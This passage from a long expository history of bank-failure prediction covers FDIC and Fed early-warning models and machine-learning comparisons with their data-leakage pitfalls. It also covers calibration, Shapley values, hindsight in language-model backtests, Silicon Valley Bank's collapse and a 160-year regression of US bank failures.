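| Deposits of $100,000 or more / assets | +12.1 points | +3.6 points |
| Demand deposits / assets | −6.3 points | −0.4 points |
| Commercial real estate loans / assets | +3.5 points | +1.1 points |
| Fee income / assets | +0.3 points | +1.9 points |
| Total assets | +$88 million | −$51 million |

Large deposits had lost most of their value as a warning sign. The FDIC's researchers had already suspected that they were a marker for Texas. Foreclosed property, once one of the best predictors, had also weakened. The gap one quarter before failure fell from 3.1 points in the earlier period to 1.5 in the later one. High fee income had become a sign of trouble.

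But the later period had only 44 failures in nine years, and King and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from them. With so few failures, a few unusual banks can change the averages substantially. Failures in good times also tend to have unusual causes, including fraud, so they may reveal little about which banks will fail in a recession. Some patterns had not changed, including how capital declined before failure.

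Other economists dealt with the shortage of failures by predicting downgrades instead, which remained common enough in the 1990s for a model to be refitted regularly. Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan (2002) built such a model. King and colleagues report that after extensive tests its designers kept the same predictors as SEER's failure model, which suggests that the old ratios were still useful for predicting downgrades.

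The FDIC and the St. Louis Fed also built models to identify risky banks before losses appeared. In 2000 the FDIC refitted its growth-monitoring system as a logit model that predicted downgrades three years ahead, mainly from loan growth and reliance on borrowed money and large deposits. In back-tests on 1996–2000, 0.76% of the banks it ranked in the riskiest 2% failed within five years, compared with 0.09% of those in roughly the safest four-fifths. The St. Louis Fed designed its model to find banks that grew fast on insured or secured funding while their capital ratios fell, because the owners of such banks had less of their own money at stake and the lenders had little reason to care about the risk.

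The FDIC's Real Estate Stress Test, also from 2000, was deliberately based on old failures, to estimate what would happen to each bank if the New England property slump were repeated. Economists regressed the condition of New England banks in December 1990 on their accounts for December 1987, applied the weights to current accounts, and used SCOR to turn the forecasts into ratings. The main risk factor was lending for construction and land development. Tests on other property slumps indicated that the model could identify vulnerable banks three to seven years ahead. The FDIC's *Banking Review* published an article on the danger of property slumps to banks in 2003, four years before the crisis.

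The two approaches to old data thus gave different results for commercial property lending. The failures of 1995–2003 suggested that it mattered less than before, but in the New England model it was the main danger.

### The old models in the new crisis

No insured US bank failed in 2005 or 2006, but 25 failed in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010. In February 2007, before this surge in failures, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the FDIC had analysed SCOR's performance once but was not routinely evaluating its off-site systems.

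Gary Whalen, by then at the OCC, carried out a test of how models from calm years would have coped. Whalen (2010), in *Are Early Warning Models Still Useful Tools for Bank Supervisors?*, fitted five hazard models to accounts from 1997, 1999, 2000, 2001 and 2002. Each predicted whether a national bank rated 1 or 2, with no more than $1 billion of assets, would get a 3 or worse within about two years. He then applied the models, without refitting, to later accounts and listed the 500 banks that each ranked as riskiest. These are the results for the model fitted to accounts from 2000:

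| Accounts from the end of | All banks downgraded | Downgrades on the list | Precision | Banks on the list that failed by June 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 4.8% | 60% | 9% | 18 of 25 |
| 2004 | 4.3% | 67% | 9% | 18 of 26 |
| 2005 | 3.5% | 74% | 7% | 17 of 24 |
| 2006 | 11.1% | 63% | 19% | 15 of 22 |
| 2007 | 22.0% | 69% | 39% | 15 of 20 |

The model found a similar share of the downgrades before and during the crisis, but its precision rose fivefold. Precision rose because downgrades had become about six times as common, not because the model had become better at telling banks apart.

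The age of the model also made little difference. On the 2007 accounts, the ten-year-old model's list included 182 of the 282 downgraded banks, compared with 195 for the model fitted to 2002 accounts. Whalen concluded that supervisors did not need to refit such models often.

The results are better for failures than for downgrades. A random list of 500 would have included about eight of the later failures in each row, roughly half as many as the model found. Using the 2007 accounts, the four models with published figures missed between two and five of the 20 failures, which all came within two and a half years. Using the 2003 accounts, the model in the table missed seven of 25, and most of the 25 survived for at least another four years. Many of the table's false alarms were therefore early warnings.

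These lists were long, though, and by 2007 a list of 500 covered 39% of the banks in the test. With 300 banks on each list, the models missed between four and nine of the 20 failures. The test also left out banks that already had poor ratings, larger banks, state-chartered banks and banks less than three years old, so it covers only a small part of the crisis.

Whalen's models mostly used the predictors that Martin and the New York researchers had identified in the 1970s. All five included low earnings and some measure of bad or late loans, and four included low capital. None included construction lending, and only the 2000 model included commercial property loans, which it combined with business loans in a single ratio. With the 2003 and 2004 accounts, that model listed two to four more of the later failures than the other models with published figures, but with the 2007 accounts it did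 no better than they did. This would be expected if property lending is an early sign of risk and bad loans are a late one, but the differences are too small to rule out chance.

In a 2012 article on the banks that failed in 2009, Rebel Cole and Lawrence White found that measures of capital, bad loans, earnings and liquidity explained the failures very well, as they had in the crisis of 1985–92. Lending for construction and development, commercial property and apartment buildings also consistently raised the risk of failure, even in accounts from as early as 2004. Mortgages on single-family homes did not raise the risk. Surprisingly, holdings of mortgage-backed securities did not raise it either, although they were central to the wider financial crisis.

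The crisis therefore settled much of the argument about old data in favour of keeping the older failures. No property slump occurred between 1995 and 2003, so the failures of those years made commercial property look like a fading risk. A failure model refitted in 2005 on recent cases alone would have given property lending too little weight. Training data need to include at least one downturn of the kind the model is meant to predict, even if that downturn was 15 years ago.

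Whalen's lists of the 500 riskiest banks depend only on how the models ranked the banks, so they can't be used to check whether the predicted probabilities were right. He fitted the models to years when between 4% and 6% of banks were downgraded within the forecast period, but the rate after 2007 was 22%. Banks' worsening accounts would have raised the estimates somewhat, but the average bank's odds of a downgrade must rise about fivefold for the rate to go from 5% to 22%. A supervisor who flagged banks above a fixed probability, as the FDIC did with SCOR, would have had the same problem as the New York researchers in the 1970s, whose estimates lagged behind a worsening industry.

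## Machine learning on larger datasets, 2014 to 2026

Between 2008 and 2010, 322 insured US banks failed. Researchers who had been comparing methods on a few dozen failures now had several hundred, and computers had become fast enough to refit a model thousands of times. In many of the comparisons that followed, researchers reported that machine learning predicted failure better than logit. How much better it did depended heavily on how they divided their data between fitting and testing.

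### Random forests and boosted trees

A single decision tree, like the one the FDIC's researchers built by hand, is unstable, because one or two different failures can change a cut and everything below it. A random forest grows hundreds of trees and averages their answers. Each tree learns from its own random sample of the banks, and at each cut the program may choose only among a few randomly picked ratios. These restrictions make each tree worse but also make the trees differ, so their mistakes partly cancel out. If each tree's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has an error variance of

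ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Growing more trees shrinks only the second term, which is almost zero with 1,000 trees. Only making the trees less alike can reduce the rest. Extremely randomised trees, or extreme trees, are a variant that makes the trees even less alike by placing the candidate cuts at random.

Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Suppose 2% of banks fail. The program starts by giving every bank a 2% chance of failure, which leaves an error of 0.98 for each failed bank and −0.02 for each survivor. It then grows a small tree to predict these errors. If the errors are highest on average among banks with many bad loans, the program raises those banks' scores by a fraction of what the tree suggests. Then it recalculates the errors and grows the next tree. Adding trees does not make a random forest worse, but boosting eventually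 starts to fit chance patterns in the sample. The researcher therefore has to use held-back data to choose the number of trees, their depth and the size of each correction.

Both methods can find patterns like the FDIC's combination of high salaries and heavy lending without the researcher adding a term for each one. But a tree gives the same risk score to every bank in a final group, so a bank with less capital than any in the fitting data scores no higher than the weakest banks in that data. A logit's score keeps rising as capital falls, which may help if the next crisis is worse than the last.

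### Two studies of national crises

Researchers disagree most sharply about these methods when the task is predicting national banking crises. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) compared a logit with a decision tree, a random forest, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. The data covered 22 crises in 15 countries. The models used ten predictors, including credit, house prices and the current account, to estimate the chance of a crisis beginning 5 to 12 quarters later.

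They scored the models mainly by relative usefulness. When both kinds of error count equally, this is the share of pre-crisis quarters a model flags minus the share of calm quarters it flags. A perfect model scores 1, and a rule that always or never gives a warning scores 0.

| Method | Same data used for fitting | Forward test from mid-2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
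| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

In the forward test, Beutel and colleagues generally used only observations up to early 2003 for a forecast made in early 2006, because nobody yet knew whether a crisis would follow later observations within 12 quarters.

They argue that the forest's near-perfect fit was a sign of overfitting. Suppose half of all quarters carry an 80% chance of a crisis and the other half 20%, and a model estimates these chances exactly. With a 50% cutoff, it will still miss 20% of crises and wrongly flag 20% of calm quarters, so its relative usefulness is 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 on the data used to train it must have fitted chance outcomes as well as the underlying risk.

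The test period contained only about nine crises, nearly all part of the global crisis of 2007–08, so the models were tested on close to a single event. The cutoffs may also have hurt the forest, because Beutel and colleagues had to choose them from earlier data. The forest fit those data almost perfectly, so they gave little guidance on where to put the cutoff for new cases. But the logit had a significantly higher AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, so the forest was also worse at ranking cases by risk.

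The logit with all ten predictors kept the highest relative usefulness with a different weight on missed crises, with predictors measured as growth rates, without the 1970s, or with another list of crises. But with only macroeconomic predictors such as growth and inflation, every method, including the logit, did worse than a rule that always or never gives a warning.

Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their main test was cross-validation. They divided the observations at random into five parts, fitted the model to four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They ran the whole procedure 100 times with different divisions.

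| | Beutel and colleagues | Bluwstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 15 countries, quarterly, 1970–2016 | 17 countries, yearly, 1870–2016 |
| Crises | 22 | 48 |
| Definition of a crisis | Systemic banking crises with at least partly domestic causes | Bank runs, or jumps in defaults with large capital losses, that lead to public intervention, bankruptcies or forced mergers |
| Warning period | 5 to 12 quarters before | One or two years before |
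| Predictors | Ten, nearly all domestic | Twelve, including credit growth and the yield curve, at home and abroad |
| Choice of model settings | Cross-validation that allows for links between countries and quarters, on data before mid-2005 | Random cross-validation within each fitting sample |
| Main test | Forward in time | Random cross-validation |

The slope of the yield curve is the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate. A flat or negative slope often comes before a recession, and Bluwstein and colleagues found that it also comes before financial crises.

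In the random test, extreme trees had an AUC of 0.870 and the logit 0.822. With cutoffs set so that both caught 80% of the pre-crisis years, extreme trees wrongly flagged 219 of the 1,154 other years and the logit 367, so 26% of the trees' warnings were correct, compared with 17% of the logit's. The trees wrongly flagged 52% of the calm years before the Second World War and 10% of those after it.

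Bluwstein and colleagues also ran a forward test, in which the models forecast each year from 1946 using data that ended two years earlier:

| Method | AUC, random cross-validation | AUC, forward, 1946–2016 | AUC, forward, 2004–2016 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme trees | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| Random forest | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.846 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.911 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.872 |
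| Logit | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.867 |
| Decision tree | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.867 |

Every machine-learning method except the single decision tree still did better than the logit over the whole period, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The lead of extreme trees halved and the random forest's fell from 0.033 to 0.003, while the leads of the neural network and the support vector machine grew. From 2004 onward, close to the test period of Beutel and colleagues, the random forest did slightly worse than the logit. These results also slightly overstate every method's performance, because Bluwstein and colleagues tried two ways of rebalancing the data for each method and reported whichever did better in the test.

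The two studies therefore disagree less about forecasting than their conclusions suggest. It is still unclear why the forest was useless in one forward test and nearly as good as the logit in the other. A likely reason is that the second forest learned from crises going back to the nineteenth century, while the first learned from only about 13 crises. The studies also differed in the crises they included and the predictors they used. Beutel and colleagues left out crises with purely foreign causes because these could not be predicted from domestic data. Bluwstein and colleagues kept cases such as Germany and Switzerland in 2008, where domestic credit had been shrinking relative to the economy but banks had invested in US mortgages. Their measure of credit growth abroad helped the models recognise these cases.

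### How random splits leak information

Random cross-validation treats each country and year as a separate piece of evidence, but neighbouring years are often near-copies. If Spain in 1975 is in the fitting data and Spain in 1976 is in the test, a flexible model can recognise the second from the first. Countries in the same year are also alike, because they share a world economy. Bluwstein and colleagues measured the effect by changing the rule for dividing the data:

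| Rule for dividing the data | AUC of extreme trees |
|---|---|
| Purely random | 0.91 |
| Both years before a crisis stay together | 0.87 |
| All countries in the same year stay together | 0.88 |
| Both rules at once | 0.77 |

Their main results used the second rule. They explain that the drop to 0.77 comes mostly from the global crisis. Under the strictest rule, 2005 and 2006 fall into the same fold, so the model cannot learn from some countries that rapid global credit growth preceded that crisis and then use this to predict it in others. A forecaster in 2006 could not have done so either, which makes 0.77 a better guide than 0.87 to how the model would have performed at the time. They reported these figures only for extreme trees, so it is unclear how much the logit's score would have fallen.

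A second experiment shows how much such leakage can inflate measured performance. The simplest measure of global credit growth is the average over all countries, which gives every country the same value in a given year. Bluwstein and colleagues shuffled these values between years, which removed their information about credit. Extreme trees using this meaningless predictor alone still reached an AUC of 0.82, the same as the study's logit model with all 12 real predictors.

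This happened because each value identified its year. If most countries in the fitting data for 2006 were heading for a crisis, the trees could isolate the narrow range around that year's value and give every country in it a high score. A logit has a single weight for the predictor, so its estimate of risk can only rise or fall steadily along the whole scale. This kind of leakage therefore helps flexible methods most and can give them a lead over logit that would disappear when the models were used to forecast. Bluwstein and colleagues fixed the predictor by leaving each country out of its own global average. The corrected measure of global credit had an AUC of only 0.58 when used alone.

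Random splits also distort the choice of settings, because tuning on leaky data favours more complex models. Beutel and colleagues took care to avoid this, but their random forests still overfitted. They point out that some earlier studies favouring random forests had used cross-validation both to tune and to evaluate the models.

### Supervisors' data on single banks

Studies of single banks have the same problem, because a bank's accounts change little from one quarter to the next. Joel Suss and Henry Treitel, economists at the Bank of England, designed their test to account for this in *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning* (2019). They used confidential regulatory returns from 170 UK banks and building societies between 2006 and 2012. Too few UK banks had failed to fit a model of failure, so they predicted whether supervisors would rate a bank as high risk a year later.

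They divided the data by bank and by quarter at once. A model tested on a group of banks in certain quarters had seen neither those banks nor those quarters during fitting. They repeated this over 250 test samples and found that the random forest had a significantly higher AUC than every other method. The error rates at a 50% cutoff show the size of the gain:

| Method | High-risk banks missed | Other banks flagged |
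|---|---|---|
| Logit | 20.0% | 33.2% |
| Random forest | 16.7% | 33.6% |
| Boosted trees | 17.2% | 34.3% |
| Support vector machine | 21.9% | 30.5% |

The forest improved modestly on the logit, catching about 60 more of the roughly 1,800 high-risk observations with almost the same share of false alarms. The gap looks larger at a 25% cutoff, where the forest missed 2.2% of high-risk observations and the logit missed 6.7%, but the forest also flagged 73% of the other banks, compared with 56% for the logit.

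Their main test still allowed the fitting data to include the quarters before and after each test quarter, and they used a rolling forecast only as a check. Five of the forest's seven most important predictors were economy-wide figures, which are the same for every bank in a quarter and change smoothly. The forest could therefore have learned which part of the financial crisis an observation came from. Knowing the date would have helped a good deal, because supervisors rated banks much more harshly once the crisis began, and 57% of observations over the whole period were high risk.

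Malikkidou and Strohbach (2025), of the European Banking Authority, ran both kinds of test on large European banks in *Predicting Bank Distress in Europe*. They counted a bank as distressed when its capital or liquid assets came close to the regulatory minimum, a much milder event than failure. Their program chose 33 predictors from 7,058 candidates, using only the fitting data. The models forecast distress at least a year ahead.

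On a random fifth of the data from 2017 to mid-2022, the forest had an AUC of 0.905 and the logit 0.830. On the next five quarters, the forest had 0.932 and the logit 0.907. The forest's lead was two-thirds smaller on the later data, as one would expect if part of it came from training on the same banks in neighbouring quarters. The logit beat the neural network and the boosted trees on the later data.

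Judging from the published error rates, the later test had only 14 cases of distress among 430 observations. The forest caught 12 of them and wrongly flagged 46 other observations, while the logit caught 10 and wrongly flagged 65. If the models disagreed only on the two extra cases of distress that the forest caught, one model or the other would catch both by chance half the time.

Both institutions published this work as staff research in progress, not as a description of the systems their supervisors use. Suss and Treitel note that a supervisor who needs a transparent model might reasonably prefer the logit despite its lower accuracy.

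### An accuracy of 96% with every failure missed

When failures are rare, a program that maximises accuracy may learn to predict that no bank will fail. This happened in *Rotten Banks* (Ananyev, 2018), which used the 2008 accounts of 6,471 US banks, 203 of which later failed. Ananyev held back a random fifth of the banks for testing, 1,294 in all, of which 49 failed. Six of his methods, including a neural network, a version of the random forest and an ordinary logit, were 96% accurate but missed all 49 failures.

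These models may still have learned something. Ananyev flagged a bank only if its estimated chance of failing was at least 50%, and hardly any bank reaches that level when about 3% of them fail. He then chose a new cutoff for each method to miss as few failures as possible while flagging no more than about 10% of the survivors. With its new cutoff, the ordinary logit caught 63% of the failures and flagged 7% of the survivors, which made it far more useful even though its accuracy fell to 91%.

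With the new cutoffs, the best method was a form of boosting, which missed 24% of the failures. A logit with a penalty on large weights missed 27%. On 49 failures that is a difference of one bank. A small logit did well in another of his comparisons too. Using only six predictors that a lasso had selected, it had an AUC of 0.89, against 0.87 for a random forest that used all 58. This recalls the Chicago test of 2003, in which a logit with two predictors beat more elaborate models. (The thesis gives 50% as the cutoff for the six-predictor logit as well, but it must have been lower. The model flagged 10% of banks, and a logit's estimates average out at the failure rate in its fitting data, here 3%.)

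Ananyev fitted and tested his model on banks that went through the same crisis, so he did not test it on a later period. His sample also includes only 203 of the 503 failures the FDIC recorded between 2009 and 2018, partly because he needed complete accounts. If the missing banks were in worse shape than the others, his error rates are little guide to the cases that would have mattered most.

Malikkidou and Strohbach tried the common remedy of discarding sound banks from the fitting data until the two groups were equal. Their results on the random fifth of their data show what it does:

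| Model | Fitting data | Distress caught | Sound banks flagged | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | As it was | 39% | 4% | 0.830 | 0.107 |
| Logit | Balanced | 81% | 27% | 0.830 | 0.178 |
| Random forest | As it was | 40% | 3% | 0.923 | 0.080 |
| Random forest | Balanced | 88% | 20% | 0.905 | 0.143 |

Balancing the training data doubled the share of distressed banks that the logit caught but left the logit's AUC unchanged. The model ranked banks as well as before, but it put more of them above the 50% cutoff. Lowering the cutoff on the original model would have had much the same effect. The forest's AUC fell slightly, probably because it had fewer sound banks to learn from.

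### Calibration

The last column of that table measures whether the probabilities are right, which AUC does not. A model is well calibrated if, among all the banks to which it gives a 10% chance of distress, about 10% become distressed. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for distress and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Both better ranking and better calibration improve the score, so it needs a benchmark.

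A natural benchmark for the Brier score is a forecast that gives every bank the same probability, the base rate *b*. This forecast scores *b*(1 − *b*), or 0.145 in the European data, where *b* was 17.6%. The logit fitted to balanced data ranked the banks well but scored 0.178, so its probabilities were worse than the benchmark's. The balanced forest scored 0.143, barely better than the benchmark. The correction for samples with too many failures would have removed much of this error.

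Malikkidou and Strohbach also used balanced data for their forward test, where the problem was worse. Only 3% of the later observations were distressed, yet giving every bank the earlier rate of 17.6% would still have produced a better Brier score (0.052) than the forest (0.105) or the logit (0.122). A supervisor could have relied on either model to decide which banks to examine first, but not to estimate how many were in danger.

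Suss and Treitel checked calibration by sorting the predicted probabilities into 20 bands and comparing each band with the share of its banks that supervisors rated as high risk. The forest, the boosted trees, the support vector machine and the ordinary logit all came close to the observed shares, while nearest neighbours was unreliable at the extremes. Calibration is easier to achieve and to check when more than half the cases are positive. If only 0.5% of banks fail, the benchmark's Brier score is 0.005, which looks excellent but is no evidence of a good model, and most of the 20 bands would contain no failures.

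A model that was well calibrated on its own data can become poorly calibrated when the base rate changes, and a more flexible method does not fix this. When Beutel and colleagues switched to another list of crises, 68% of the quarters in the test period were pre-crisis quarters, far more than in the years used for fitting. The estimated probabilities were too low until the global crisis had reached most of the countries.

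### Shapley values

An examiner who receives a warning will want to know the reason for it. A logit model's score is a sum with a term for each financial ratio, so each ratio's contribution is easy to calculate, as the FDIC did with SCOR. A random forest's score is not a sum of this kind, so researchers now usually use Shapley values to divide the gap between a bank's score and the average score among the predictors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

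In a hypothetical model with two predictors, capital and bad loans, the average bank has a 2% chance of failing. For one particular bank, the estimate is 5% using only capital, 8% using only bad loans, and 20% using both. Capital adds 3 percentage points if it is added first and 12 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7.5. Bad loans add 6 points if added first and 15 if added second, so their Shapley value is 10.5. The two values sum to 18, the gap between the average bank's 2% and this bank's 20%.

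With more predictors, the calculation averages over every order in which they could enter. The UK study's 31 predictors can form more than two billion combinations, so Suss and Treitel estimated the values from a random sample of them. Because a model cannot run with a predictor missing, researchers fill the gap with values from other banks. This can create combinations that no real bank would have, such as very little capital and a very high solvency ratio.

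Bluwstein and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each predictor contributed to their crisis forecasts. The yield curve and credit growth, at home and abroad, were the most important predictors in every type of model. The effect of global credit was highly nonlinear. A researcher who knows the shape of such a relationship can improve a logit by adding a term for it.

But Shapley values show how a model uses its predictors, not whether those predictors are related to actual crises. When Bluwstein and colleagues changed how they split their data, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.77, while the pattern of Shapley values stayed much the same, apart from a smaller role for global credit. Plausible Shapley values are therefore not evidence that a test was free of leakage. Bluwstein and colleagues also compared each predictor's Shapley values with actual crises and found no match for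 public debt or the current account, although the model gave both some weight.

Two good models can also base their warnings on different predictors. In the UK study, growth in average earnings across the economy was the random forest's most important predictor but mattered much less to the logit. Suss and Treitel attribute this to the logit's inability to represent interactions, since the effect of earnings depended on unemployment and share prices. In any case, an examiner can do little with a warning about national earnings. Shapley values also don't show what would happen if a bank raised more capital, because the model is fitted to differences between banks with more capital and banks with less, which often differ in other ways too.

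### Language models that already know the outcome

All these models use numerical data. A language model, which learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text, could also use a bank's written records, such as its managers' account of the year, auditors' notes and examiners' reports. These records may improve predictions because an examiner's report can describe careless lending or weak controls before they affect any financial ratio.

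Language models are difficult to test on past bank failures because their training data may include the outcomes. A model trained on text collected up to 2025 will have processed news stories, court cases and histories about the banks that closed in 2009. If a researcher gives it a bank's 2007 annual report and asks for the chance of failure, its estimate may reflect what later happened to that bank. Dividing the banks into fitting and test groups does not help, because the model was trained on the outcomes before the experiment began. Telling the model to answer as if it were 2007 does not remove that information either.

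A model can appear to predict failure well even if it recognises only some of the failed banks. Suppose a model has no ability to judge banks but recognises 60% of those that failed and gives them the highest scores, while scoring all the others at random. Its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is close to the best forward results for national crises, but the model would be useless for predicting next year's failures.

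To check whether a model is relying on memory, a researcher can mask the bank's name, its location, its managers' names and all dates, then compare the scores with and without them. A large drop suggests that the model was relying on memory, although some of the drop may be legitimate because location affects risk. The researcher can also ask the model to name the masked bank. If it often can, the masking has failed, which is likely for large banks with a distinctive size and history.

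Masking a bank's identity does not remove general hindsight. Text written after 2008 links construction lending to many bank failures, so a model trained on it will rate a lender with a large construction portfolio as riskier even when it cannot identify the bank. A forecaster in 2005 did not have that evidence in the same form. To exclude this hindsight, researchers need a model whose training text ends before the date of each forecast. They have to train it specially on the smaller amount of text that survives from earlier years, so it may write and reason less well than a current model.

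The alternative is to test a current model only on banks that failed after its training text ended. This is a true forward test, provided the developers have not since updated the model with newer text. But in many years only a handful of US banks fail, so collecting as many failures as the 49 in Ananyev's test could take a decade, and by then the model would be long out of use.

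## Silicon Valley Bank and the long record of failures, 2023 to 2026

Few US banks failed in 2023, but three of them were among the four largest bank failures in the country's history. The first to fail was Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) of Santa Clara, California, which served technology companies and their investors. California's bank regulator closed it on 10 March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review. SVB had very few bad loans, so it did not show the warning sign that most early-warning models had relied on since the 1970s.

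### A failure without bad loans

SVB's assets more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, according to American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags*. Its customers deposited far more than it could lend, and it put much of the surplus into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. Rates rose sharply in 2022.

When rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year, and the rate on such bonds rises to 4%. A buyer will now pay only about $80 for it:

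1.5/1.04 + 1.5/1.04² + … + 101.5/1.04¹⁰ = 79.7.

The borrower has missed no payments and will repay the full $100 when the bond matures, so accounting rules let a bank that intends to hold the bond until then keep reporting it at cost. If the bank has $100 million of assets, including $45 million of such bonds, and $9 million of capital, its accounts look strong, but selling the bonds would wipe out its capital.

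SVB was close to this position. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their stated value, and its parent company had about $16 billion of equity. A bank can often survive such losses if its depositors stay. But about 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first bad news.

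On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and would raise new capital. The Fed's inspector general found that management had communicated this plan badly, which along with other market events set off the withdrawals (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and the regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The latest Call Report was for 31 December, so a model that relied on quarterly reports could not have detected the run itself.

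Models trained on loan losses would have treated SVB's bonds as a sign of safety. Loans made up only about 35% of its assets. Based on that ratio alone, Whalen's 1991 hazard model would have estimated that SVB was about a third less likely to fail than a bank with the survivors' average of 51%. Its earnings, late loans and reported capital would also have looked sound. Rapid growth was a familiar warning sign, but the FDIC had found that it predicts failure only three or more years ahead.

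Call Reports, which are public, give the market value of a bank's bonds and, for larger banks, an estimate of uninsured deposits. Most models did not use these figures because bank failures since the 1980s had given modelers little reason to.

Examiners identified weaknesses in SVB's management of interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but raised them only as written advice or verbal remarks, according to the Fed's review as quoted in American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. In November 2022 they planned to lower SVB's rating for sensitivity to market risk, but the bank failed before they finished the downgrade. The inspector general found that the Fed did not lower SVB's composite CAMELS rating from a satisfactory 2 until August 2022. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated SVB's vulnerabilities as it grew and had done too little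 about those they did identify. A model that used the ratings would therefore have missed much of what examiners knew.

### A regression on 160 years of accounts

SVB's collapse revived the question of whether banks fail because depositors run or because the banks are already insolvent. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) addresses it by testing how well banks' accounts predict failure over most of US banking history. The figures below come from the full text of the earlier version (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025).

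Their data cover 37,361 banks, made up of national banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. The total counts about 3,700 national banks twice because they operated in both periods. Of the 5,120 failures, 2,887 came before 1935 and 2,233 after 1959.

The model is an ordinary linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome, the method Meyer and Pifer had used in 1970:

chance of failure = *a* + *b*₁I + *b*₂N + *b*₃(I × N) + growth + economy + age.

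For the modern period, Correia and colleagues measure insolvency risk with I, which is net income divided by assets. N is noncore funding (time deposits and borrowed money) divided by assets. Noncore funding costs more than ordinary deposits, and weak banks tend to rely on it. Banks did not have to publish income statements before 1934, so for that period I is the share of equity that came from retained profits, and N is borrowing other than deposits.

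The growth term sorts banks into fifths by their growth over the past three years, so the estimated risk can be high for both the slowest and the fastest growers. The economy term covers national output growth and inflation. Correia and colleagues left out banks less than three years old, which tend to fail for different reasons.

The term I × N allows losses to matter more at banks with expensive funding. In the modern one-year model, a fall in income from 1% of assets to −3% has this effect:

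| Noncore funding / assets | Addition to the chance of failure within a year |
|---|---|
| 10% (lower than at about nine banks in ten) | 1.0 percentage point |
| 36% (average) | 5.5 points |
| 56% (higher than at about nine banks in ten) | 8.9 points |

They tested the model with an expanding window. For the modern period, they fitted it to the first ten years of data, used it to forecast the next failures, added another year, refitted it and repeated this up to 2024. These are the AUCs from that test:

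| Predictors (all models include the bank's age) | Horizon | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency measure | 1 year | 0.774 | 0.942 |
| Noncore funding | 1 year | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| Both, and their interaction | 1 year | 0.846 | 0.946 |
| All predictors | 1 year | 0.851 | 0.945 |
| All predictors | 3 years | 0.810 | 0.869 |
| All predictors | 5 years | 0.775 | 0.805 |

In the modern period, income alone predicts failure one year ahead nearly as well as all the predictors together, which leaves machine-learning methods little room to improve the ranking of banks at that horizon. There is more room at five years, when most banks that will later fail do not yet report losses. Growth also matters more at five years. The fastest-growing fifth of banks had a five-year chance of failure 0.8 percentage points higher than the middle fifth, while the average was 1.5%. At one year, fast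 growth made no significant difference.

The 0.945 mostly reflects performance during crises, when most of the failures happened. The model fitted to the whole modern period had an AUC of 0.95 for 1982–94 and 0.97 for 2007–24, but only 0.85 for 1959–81 and 0.86 for 1994–2006. Calm years have fewer failures, and the agencies' economists had found that these more often have unusual causes such as fraud.

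### Thirty-one failures and a thousand false alarms

With a cutoff that flags 10% of surviving banks, the model catches 92% of modern failures a year ahead, compared with 67% of those before 1934. About 0.34% of modern banks failed in an average year. At that rate, 34 banks in an industry of 10,000 would fail, and the model would catch about 31 of them. It would also flag nearly 1,000 of the 9,966 survivors, so about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

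A stricter cutoff gives a much shorter list. The table applies the error rates that Correia and colleagues published to the same 10,000 banks:

| Bank flagged if its estimated chance of failure exceeds | Failures caught (of 34) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 31 | 827 | 4% |
| 3% | 28 | 309 | 8% |
| 5% | 25 | 149 | 14% |
| 10% | 17 | 40 | 30% |

These rates come from the regression fitted to the whole period, but its AUC is 0.008 higher than in the expanding-window test, so real forecasts would have been only slightly worse. The 5% cutoff would suit a supervisor with few examiners, since it still catches about three-quarters of the failures and requires fewer than 200 visits.

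The percentages in the first column are poor estimates of risk. By the same published rates, banks with an estimated chance of failure between 1% and 1.5% failed only about 0.14% of the time. The linear regression fits a straight line to a risk that stays near zero for most banks and climbs steeply for a few. Correia and colleagues also fitted a logit, which ranked the banks about equally well (AUC 0.939) and gave much better probabilities. Banks with a logit estimate between 0.5% and 1% failed about 0.8% of the time.

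The model's highest scores are much more reliable than its typical warning. Even in the expanding-window test, 47% of flagged banks fail within a year when the cutoff is so strict that the model catches only a tenth of failures.

### Runs and insolvency before deposit insurance

If runs struck sound banks at random, past accounts could not predict which banks would fail. The best period to look for such runs is before federal deposit insurance, when depositors had much more to lose. From 1880 to 1934, deposits at failing banks fell by an average of 14% between the last accounts and failure, compared with 2.5% from 1993 to 2024.

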